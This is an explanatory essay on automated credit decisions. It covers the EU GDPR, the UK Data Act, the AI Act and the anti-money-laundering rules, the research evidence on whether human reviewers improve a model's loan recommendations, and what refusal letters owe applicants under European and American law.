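EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though the German objections he reports concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. A draft report by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards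 on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree, the 2018 rules and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

### The British rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A British bank no longer needs an exception to let software refuse an ordinary loan. It still needs a lawful reason to process the applicant's data, but its legitimate business interests can usually provide one.

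In return, the bank must provide safeguards by telling the applicant about the decision and enabling her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions remain largely in place for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, so the caterer's hospital letter would cause the same problem in the UK as in France.

British law, unlike the EU text, also defines a solely automated decision: one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which includes credit scoring. An officer who signs off after reading only the score therefore adds little that would count as meaningful involvement.

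Ministers can make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not meaningful, subject to a vote in Parliament. A government could use that power to reclassify the three-minute review without any bank changing what its reviewers do. Under the older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it. The ICO consulted on new guidance for the reformed articles in 2026. Banks can use such guidance to see what the regulator will look for, but judges need not follow it even once it is final. Judges may also take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice gave it after Brexit.

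### The AI Act

A bank whose officers are meaningfully involved in credit decisions may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 still applies. The Act classifies AI systems by their intended use and puts the heaviest duties, short of a ban, on those it calls high-risk. These include systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, whether the system refuses the applicant itself or gives its estimate to an officer who then decides.

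Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so a model that predicts loan defaults stays on the list. Software that extracts income figures from payslips has a good claim to exemption. A tool that summarises an applicant's finances is harder to classify, because describing her income as irregular already partly evaluates her. A scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, however many applicants it rejects.

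Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

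Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to take each decision. A bank could let the model refuse applicants automatically while a trained team monitors the results, reverses individual refusals and can switch the model off. That arrangement might satisfy Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no exception applied. If an officer really decides every case, Article 22 does not apply, but the model he uses must still meet the AI Act's requirements. Supervisors therefore have to check compliance with both laws to know whether a bank treats its applicants properly.

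The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A mistaken fraud flag can do more immediate damage than a refused loan, which at least leaves the applicant with her current account. Wells Fargo, for example, froze customers' accounts for weeks. The exemption exists because a bank has to stop a fraudulent transfer within seconds, and heavy duties might discourage it from using better detection. This is a good reason to let software pause a payment, but not to leave an account frozen for a fortnight, because by then a person has had plenty of time to review it. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to such a freeze if nobody reviews it, although national law may authorise automated decisions against fraud.

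Banks were due to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the EU's simplification package moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that this part was adopted on 29 June 2026, about a month before the old deadline. Models already in service when the duties begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives banks a reason to leave old models unchanged.

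### Decisions about suspicious customers

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which will apply from July 2027, sets a stricter rule for decisions that banks take to prevent money laundering. It allows banks to use automated processes and AI for these decisions under certain conditions. Article 76 requires "meaningful human intervention" whenever a bank decides to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer, or change how closely it checks a customer.

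A human must be involved even if the customer consents to an automated decision or a contract needs one. This requirement also covers decisions from processes involving AI, even if software did only part of the work. The bank may use only data it collected for its money-laundering checks. The customer can generally ask for an explanation and challenge the result, but not when the bank has reported a suspicion to the authorities.

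The rule about closer checks may turn out to be the expensive one. Consider a bank with two million customers whose software moves one in a thousand of them to a different level of scrutiny each day:

2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000 decisions

2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours

Reviewing each change for three minutes, which was already too short for a loan, would take the bank 100 hours of work a day. The bank might prefer to have a committee approve the software's rules once and count that as the human intervention. This would be hard to defend because the text requires human intervention in "any decision" on the list, to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The committee can't check whether a decision about a particular customer is accurate by approving a general rule.

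The list does not include refusing a single payment by an existing customer. Under this article, a bank could have to involve a person before it asks the caterer for more documents about her cash income, but not before it blocks her payment to a supplier.

### Prohibition and permission

EU and British law separate advice from decision at nearly the same point, but they differ in what follows once a bank lets AI make the decision, as the refusal of the €20,000 loan shows.

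| How the bank refuses | EU: Article 22 | Britain: Articles 22A to 22D | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses alone | Unlawful without an exception | Lawful with safeguards, subject to limits on sensitive data | High-risk; people must be able to oversee it |
| Officer signs unread | Probably the same | Probably the same | The same |
| Officer weighs the file and can change the result | Article does not apply to the bank, but an outside agency's score may still count as a decision | Articles do not apply | The same |

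A prohibition with exceptions matches the strict reading, under which AI only advises, because a bank must justify any other use. Permission with safeguards matches the permissive reading. The money-laundering rule comes closest to the strict reading because it requires a person even when the customer would be happy without one.

The strict approach protects people who never complain. Under the British rules, an applicant gets human review only if she knows she can ask for it and does so. The same is true in the EU whenever a bank can rely on the contract exception, so the protection there depends heavily on how narrowly courts read "necessary". If the Council's recital becomes law, the two systems will differ much less in lending than their wording suggests.

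The permissive approach can make better use of a bank's staff. If four officers have enough time to spend three minutes on each of 600 refusals, they could instead spend two and a half hours on each of the 12 that applicants contest, enough to read a year of bank statements and phone an employer. But the applicants who object may be the most confident ones rather than the ones the model got wrong, so a bank would do well to also review a random sample of uncontested refusals.

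In Britain, a bank can admit that its software makes decisions, provided it notifies customers and runs a working appeals desk. This gives the bank less reason to have employees sign decisions without time to review them. The SCHUFA judgment has a similar effect in the EU because the legal test is how much the score influences the decision, even when a person signs it.

Neither approach requires a check on whether anyone with authority chose the cut-off. A bank in either place could keep the vendor's default of 8%, have a competent officer reconsider every refusal that an applicant contests, and meet all the safeguards in these articles.

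## What human review adds to an automated recommendation

European and British law treat review by a competent person as a protection for applicants. Review protects them only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce, which has to be checked by counting both.

### When review raises the error rate

Suppose a model's recommendation is wrong in a share *p* of cases. "Wrong" here means that an expert with the whole file and plenty of time, applying the bank's own cut-off, would have decided differently. The reviewer overturns a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones. The remaining errors are the wrong recommendations he lets through plus the right ones he spoils:

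final error rate = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Take a model that is wrong in 8% of cases (a figure unrelated to the 8% cut-off) and two reviewers who each catch 30% of its mistakes. One of them also overturns 4% of the right recommendations, and the other only 1%. In 1,000 files, they produce these results:

| | Overturns 4% of right recommendations | Overturns 1% of right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
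| Model's mistakes corrected | 24 | 24 |
| Model's mistakes left | 56 | 56 |
| New mistakes | 37 | 9 |
| Final error rate | 9.3% | 6.5% |

The first reviewer caught as many of the model's mistakes as his colleague did, but he made the bank's decisions worse overall. Review lowers the error rate only if more than half of the overrides are right. With this model, a reviewer must be at least 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one to avoid raising the error rate. If the model were wrong in only 2% of cases, he would have to be 49 times as likely. A more accurate model therefore makes it harder for the same reviewer to reduce errors.

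The formula counts all errors equally, but a bank would not. A default on the €20,000 loan costs the bank €9,000, while rejecting a borrower who would have repaid costs it about €783 in income. The applicant may weigh the two mistakes very differently.

### Experiments with lenders

The largest experiment compared human underwriters with an automated system, without any review. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a big American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to its human underwriters or the new system. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower.

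The 2025 journal version of *Rise of the Machines* reports an experiment in which humans and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse than the machine as loans became riskier and more complex. This is evidence against the common assumption that machines should handle the easy cases and humans the hard ones.

Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender imposed stricter terms on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, and they approved a suspicious number of risky borrowers just below that line. In that range, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years. This is strong evidence against leaving such loans to underwriters alone, but it does not show how well they would have corrected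 the machine, because they never saw its recommendations.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing human review. They worked with a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell on credit. In November 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers received a slider that let them raise or lower the credit line the model recommended. Late payments then fell by 13% more for the suppliers with the slider than for the others. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information.

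When several suppliers were competing for a customer, however, the slider made late payment worse. Orders to the suppliers who had it also grew by 68% more. These suppliers may have knowingly accepted worse payers to win sales, while the model was trained only to predict who would pay late. Whether their overrides were mistakes depends on the lender's goal, which somebody with authority has to decide. The experiment also has limits. It followed payments for only two months, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Suppliers without a slider could already depart from the score to some extent, so the experiment measured only the effect of giving suppliers more discretion.

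*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a later experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and algorithm together outperformed either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that following the algorithm was usually the sensible choice and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the formula predicts.

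The evaluators' best clue was an apparent contradiction in the algorithm's output, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan alongside mostly favourable facts. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements with it more accurate, but not much more frequent. According to Lu, they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang describe a related field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators also did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanation.

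### Thirty minutes with the applicant

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company used loan officers until 2020, then AI alone, and in 2023 it brought officers back to make the final decision. An AI system recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour. The imaginary bank's reviewers get a tenth of that time with each file when they have 600 a day.

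Of the loans the officers approved in 2024, 61% were ones the AI had recommended refusing. On average, the officers lent more than the AI suggested, for longer, and at a lower interest rate (14.5% instead of 18.2%). The study's introduction says that they increased profit on average, but its detailed results show the opposite. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 13,377 on the AI's terms. The officers did slightly better than the AI on 52% of the loans and much worse on a few. Chen and colleagues call the overall result inconclusive, which seems right, especially because they could not observe the applicants whom officers refused and had to assume that borrowers would have repaid equally well on the AI's terms.

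The study is more informative about when officers help. They did better when they had information the model lacked, such as that a borrower's son was willing to help with the interest or that a worrying lawsuit was one the borrower had brought himself. They did worse with applicants from their own home town, at busy times of day and around public holidays. They also did worse when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, which a large screen in their meeting room displayed in real time.

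In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. Afterwards, personal ties and pressure to approve did less damage and inside knowledge helped more, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more damage.

### When conditions change

All of these comparisons took place in fairly normal times. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans made before and after the pandemic began. Nissan's and Volkswagen's lending arms were more likely to automate a decision if the applicant's credit score was above certain thresholds. Khoei compared loans on either side of those thresholds and found no significant difference between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic. After it began, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years than loans underwritten by people.

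That estimate is hard to take at face value, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points, so the method multiplies any small difference between the two groups more than tenfold. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans after the shock, while the models had no data on the new conditions. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

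Human review is partly a form of insurance for a bank. A reviewer who adds nothing in a normal year may still be worth keeping in case conditions stop resembling the data the model was trained on. But she can help then only if she still knows how to judge a loan without the model.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias lowers both *h* and *f*, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation neither corrects errors nor introduces new ones. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Its main drawback is a higher *f*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found signs of both in an experiment with professionals.

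For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. About a third of the professionals chose without help, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans.

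Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the discriminatory AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were no less likely to follow it than to follow the fair AI.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A reviewer can apparently ignore most of a machine's advice and still adopt its biases. The stakes were small, since participants in the banking role earned an average of €4.40. People might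 be more careful with real loans, but they might also be more tired.

Reviewers may pay less attention when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), modelled this effect and tested it by hiring 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI.

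The formula shows how a bank could end up with more errors after upgrading its model. Suppose the old model is wrong in 8% of cases, and alert reviewers catch half of its mistakes but change 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The final error rate is about 4.9%. The bank then buys a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, but its reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of the mistakes. If they still change 1% of the right answers to wrong ones, the final error rate rises to about 5.5%.

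The EU's AI Act tries to address automation bias by making overseers aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough when system design and working conditions also cause the bias. Their doubt is consistent with the Joint Research Centre's results, in which a direct warning did not protect participants.

None of these experiments tested a language model that writes a full argument for its recommendation. A persuasive memorandum could make a wrong recommendation look sound, so reviewers might miss more errors. It could also help them, because a written argument gives them more chances to spot a contradiction. Models have improved a lot since most of these experiments, so reviewers today probably need to be more selective than the participants were.

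### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing. If they cannot, the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer for mistakes that the system made likely.

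A bank could easily do the same. If customers complain about its model, it can reply that an experienced officer reviews every refusal, even if the reviews raise the error rate from 8% to 9.3%. When a bad refusal comes to light, the file names the officer but not the managers who bought the model and decided how many reviewers to employ.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Most organisations seem far from that standard. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of British organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, and 67% say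 they check significantly. These figures do not show how many errors the checks find.

Green is too pessimistic about reviewers in lending, where Costello and Wang found that people can improve on a model. But those people had information they could use, such as private knowledge of a customer or an explanation that did not make sense. Green's conclusion still holds, because if review sometimes helps and sometimes harms, a bank cannot assume that its own review helps.

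The Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews also give some support to his worry about blame. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI. Reviewers like these might correct a mistyped income but would be unlikely to tell the credit committee that its cut-off was unfair.

### The victims of human discretion

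Human review can catch the machine's wrongful refusals, which is usually what people who insist on it have in mind. The reviewer who overturns 4% of correct recommendations does catch some, but he also reverses 37 correct decisions in every 1,000 files. Some of those applicants would have received a loan without his review. They will probably never find out, because a refusal signed by an officer looks like ordinary judgement.

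A human reviewer's mistakes are also unlikely to fall evenly across applicants. In the European experiment, Germans favoured Germans and Italians favoured Italians when they stated their preferences. At the Chinese lender, applicants from an officer's home town seem to have had an easier time, which is unfair to everyone else. An applicant's chances should not depend on whether her file arrives during a rush. Liu compared loan officers at another Chinese lender with a machine-learning model, using more than 30,000 loans from 2011 to 2015. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers used fewer of the available facts than the model did and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

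Both officers and models can discriminate, and models can do so on a much larger scale. A bank can test a model for bias by running it twice on the same file, changing only the applicant's nationality, and comparing the results. An officer given both versions would remember the first when judging the second, so his discretion is harder to check for bias, even when it is no more biased than the model.

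This is a strong argument against unlimited overrides, but it does not justify removing reviewers. Lu and Zhang found that full information and machine explanations together reduced gender bias among evaluators. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists did not perform better on average when given an AI's predictions, but did when given information about the patient's context. A sensible bank would encourage overrides based on a fact the model did not have, such as a hospital letter explaining two months of low income, and discourage those based on a general feeling about figures the model had already used.

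### Telling review from rubber-stamping

Banks often look at how frequently reviewers override the model. The figure is cheap to collect and nearly useless by itself. Both banks in this example have an override rate of 1%:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Wrong ones overturned | 90% | 5% |
| Right ones overturned | 0.1% | 0.65% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
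| Final error rate | 0.2% | 8.2% |

Bank A has an excellent model and alert reviewers, while Bank B has a mediocre model and reviewers who sign off on almost anything. An override target would not help, because Bank B's reviewers could meet it by overriding recommendations at random.

A bank can measure *h* directly by planting errors in the reviewers' queue, such as an income missing a zero or a recommendation that contradicts the documents, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The bank needs to plant enough errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 6 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, whereas catching 60 of 200 would narrow the range to about 24% to 37%. The errors should also vary in difficulty, since a reviewer who spots every missing zero may still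 overlook a misleading summary.

A bank can measure how much the model's recommendation influences reviewers by having comparable officers decide a sample of the same files without seeing it. If reviewers who see the recommendation agree with the model on 97% of files, and officers who don't see it agree on only 80%, the recommendation is changing about 17 decisions in every 100. Those changes may be good or bad, depending on how often the model is right in those cases. To find out, an expert panel with plenty of time could judge the files on which the two groups differ, which would also give an estimate of *f*.

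Later outcomes provide the strongest evidence, but they take years and can test only a reviewer's approvals, not the refusals she upholds. A bank could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it earns €783 on each €20,000 loan that is repaid, it would lose about €97 per loan on average by lending to applicants with a 9% risk of default. A thousand such loans would cost just under €100,000 and would be about enough to tell a true risk of 9% from one of 7%. The credit committee would have to approve the experiment because the loans fall outside the cut-off, and the bank should exclude applicants whom a default would ruin.

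These tests take staff time, and review is already expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent that served a bank's customers. A bank that spends this much on review can also afford to test whether it works.

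### Review that adds no accuracy

Human review may still be needed even if the tests show that reviewers make no difference to the error rate. Pan argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. Many customers would agree, since the ICO reports that 91% of British adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, apparently because they found it more appealing and not because they thought it was better.

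That is a benefit if the advice is good and customers would otherwise ignore it. Green fears the same effect because a banker's name could also make bad advice more appealing. Customers' comfort with a decision cannot show that the bank was entitled to decide as it did, because acceptance is different from legitimacy.

A better argument for human review is that an officer who has read the file and can refuse might stop a decision that the committee never imagined when it approved the model. Her power to refuse can matter even if she uses it once in ten years, just as a board's power to dismiss the chief executive matters in years when nobody is dismissed. But if she has no time to read the file, or would be punished for refusing, her signature adds nothing to the authority that the committee has already given.

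A bank has good reason to pay an officer to review each repossession of a family's home, even if she almost never disagrees with the model. The decision is rare, serious and hard to reverse, so someone should consider the whole case. For 600 routine refusals a day, the bank would do better to let the software decide openly under the committee's mandate and keep the reviewers for contested cases.

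## What a bank owes the customer it refuses

An applicant can contest a refusal only if she knows the reasons for it. If a bank lets its software refuse 600 people a day and has officers review only the refusals that applicants contest, an applicant's chance of reaching an officer depends heavily on what the refusal letter tells her.

### Lazar's publicity requirement

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that power needs explaining even when the explanation makes no difference to the person affected. Under what he calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether people with power over them follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it.

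Procedures restrain the powerful only if people can detect breaches and hold the powerful to the procedures. Authority also depends on publicity, because authorising someone is like consenting, which requires people to know what they are agreeing to and be able to withdraw. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. Each constable was chosen, but none can show it, so a resident seems to have no reason to obey when a constable orders them to pick up litter. A bank whose credit committee approved the 8% cut-off but kept no minutes has a similar problem.

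Software can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because it has too many parts for any one person to follow, or because machine learning finds patterns that even its builders cannot interpret. Publishing the code only removes the secrecy. According to Lazar, people need to know which rule the system applied, what data it used, whether a slightly different input would have changed the result, and who authorised it, but they do not need an account of every calculation. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, software sent false debt notices to people on benefits because it averaged their income over time. Once the rule became public, anyone could see that the government was not justified in applying it.

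People happily take a medicine that works even if nobody knows why. Lazar answers this objection by pointing out that trials can verify the medicine, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Lending meets these conditions only in part. Repayment records test the model only on the people it accepted. Neither side wants a default, but a wrongful refusal costs the bank about €783 in income, while the applicant may lose the car she needs to get to work.

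### A customer who can go elsewhere

Lazar wrote mainly about governments and online platforms. He says most companies exercise power merely "by our leave", meaning that society permits them to do so but they do not act in society's name. Such a company must be able to show that it has this permission, but the full procedural standards may not apply to it. A bank refusing a loan seems to fit this description, so it owes the customer less than a court would.

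Lazar also thinks explanations are owed primarily to the political community. Giving a supervisor full access to the bank's model might satisfy that duty even if the applicant never received a reason. His argument therefore supports inspection more strongly than a letter to the applicant. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a better basis for the letter in *The Right to Explanation* (2021), which appeals to people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves. The applicant needs reasons so that she can correct a mistake or decide what to do next.

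Competition weakens her claim against any one lender, but only if the lenders make different mistakes. Take 9,200 applicants who would repay, and five banks that each wrongly refuse 10% of them:

- If the banks' mistakes are independent, the expected number refused by all five is 9,200 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.09 people.
- If all five use the same score and cut-off, it is 920 people.

Real lenders fall in between, since they build different models but often buy data from the same credit agencies. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision by one firm may wrong nobody, but that the same decision repeated across a market can shut people out of it. A small bank with its own model can fairly suggest that an applicant try another bank, but a bank that uses the same score as its neighbours cannot.

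Lazar also objects to relying on customer choice. If a careless company is excused because its customers can leave, that excuse depends on its competitors spending money to be careful.

### Three refusal letters

Return to the self-employed caterer whose income almost disappeared in March and April while she recovered from surgery. She wants €20,000 for a family car, and the model puts her risk of default at 9%. The bank could send her this:

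> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, we regret that we cannot offer you a loan at this time because you did not meet our lending criteria.

The letter is true, but it would be equally true of the other 599 people the bank refused that day. An engineer might prefer to send her the facts:

> A logistic regression model with 64 variables assessed your application. It estimated your probability of default at 0.090, above the threshold of 0.080. The largest contributions to the log-odds came from INC_LOW_12M, with a value of 2 (+0.31), and REV_UTIL, with a value of 0.46 (+0.12).

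This is accurate, and it even contains what she needs. INC_LOW_12M counts the months in the past year when her income was unusually low. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so the effect of those two months is easy to remove:

ln(0.09 ÷ 0.91) = −2.31

−2.31 − 0.31 = −2.62, which corresponds to a probability of 6.8%

Without the two bad months she would have been below the cut-off. Hardly any applicant could work that out from the letter, so the bank should do it for her:

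> We have refused your application for a loan of €20,000. Our software made this decision, and no member of staff has looked at it yet. It estimated a 9% risk that you would not repay, and our credit committee accepts up to 8% for loans of this size. The main reason was your income in March (€210) and April (€180), which we took from your bank statements. In other months you earned about €3,100. If those two months had been like the rest, the estimate would have been 6.8% and we would have approved the loan. If these figures are wrong, or the drop is unlikely to happen again, you can write to us within 30 days. Invoices or bookings since May would help. A loan officer who has the power to approve the loan will read your whole file and send you her reasons within ten working days.

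Now she can check the figures, and she knows what evidence to send and that the person reading it can change the result.

The bank can still choose which comparison to show her. The technical letter's other entry, REV_UTIL, is the share of her card limit she has used. Clearing that debt would have lowered the estimate only to 8.1%, so the bank would refuse her again if she followed a letter advising her to reduce her debts.

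### Why the bank relies on the score

The letter with the caterer's income figures explains how the model reached 9%, but it does not justify using the model. Lazar distinguishes an explanation, which tells people how and why a decision came about, from a mere justification, which shows only that the decision was permissible. The caterer might accept every figure and still ask why two bad months should count against someone whose trade is seasonal.

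To justify the refusal, the bank would have to go beyond the model's arithmetic and show that past borrowers with such months defaulted more often, that this holds for self-employed people as well as employees, and that the committee had a good reason to choose 8%. Being able to explain a refusal is not enough to justify it, since a model that marks people down for living in a poor district may be easy to explain. A bank can also have most of a justification without an explanation, if it has tested an opaque model thoroughly but cannot tell why one applicant scored badly.

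The explanation and the justification for a refusal lead to different complaints. A loan officer can correct a wrong figure or make an exception for a temporary illness, but only the committee can change how the bank treats seasonal work. The explanation has to be about the individual applicant, but the justification is much the same for everyone, so a bank could publish it once, listing the kinds of data it uses, how it tested them and who approved the cut-off.

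### Reasons under American law

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days. If it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the express terms of Regulation B, saying that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is too vague.

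The law does not require a letter as useful as the one with the income figures. In its official interpretation of Regulation B, the CFPB says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The caterer's bank could give only "income history" as its reason, and the Act would not require it to reconsider.

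Lenders also have some freedom in picking the main reasons. Under the interpretation, they can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the caterer scores 12 points for regular income and 25 for card debt. People who just passed average 30 and 38, so her larger shortfall against them is in income (18 points, versus 13 for card debt). All applicants average 34 and 52, so her larger shortfall against that average is in card debt (27 points, versus 22 for income). A list of four reasons would probably include both, but a model with hundreds of variables has many more possible reasons than the list can hold.

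In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason did not fit the case. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025) that called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

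The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the regulation's official interpretation, so the duty remains. The 2023 advice follows from that interpretation, since a lender that ticks a reason that does not fit has not accurately described what it scored. But a bank that ignores the duty now has less to fear from the CFPB, which announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require.

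In April 2026, the bureau rewrote parts of Regulation B. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the core changes. The most important change concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral criterion unintentionally disadvantages a protected group more than others. If counting the caterer's low-income months mostly excludes women who have been on maternity leave, that effect alone does not make the criterion unlawful under the new rule. American applicants have therefore kept their right to an explanation but lost one of the main ways to make a lender justify its criteria.

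NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB's Regulation B rule took effect on 21 July and that a lawsuit seeks to overturn it. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that, as of August, the case was on a long timetable and Illinois had passed its own disparate impact standard for credit decisions.

### Explanations under European law

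The main European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

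An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the order, decided the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing further. When she sued again, a court-appointed expert proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check the company's account.

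The Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand the explanation, because its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The caterer's technical letter would therefore probably not meet this standard, while the letter with the 6.8% figure probably would.

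Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court said a company must show the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK had good reason to doubt the explanation she received, and people can rarely tell whether a simple explanation is true. Review by an authority or court helps with that problem.

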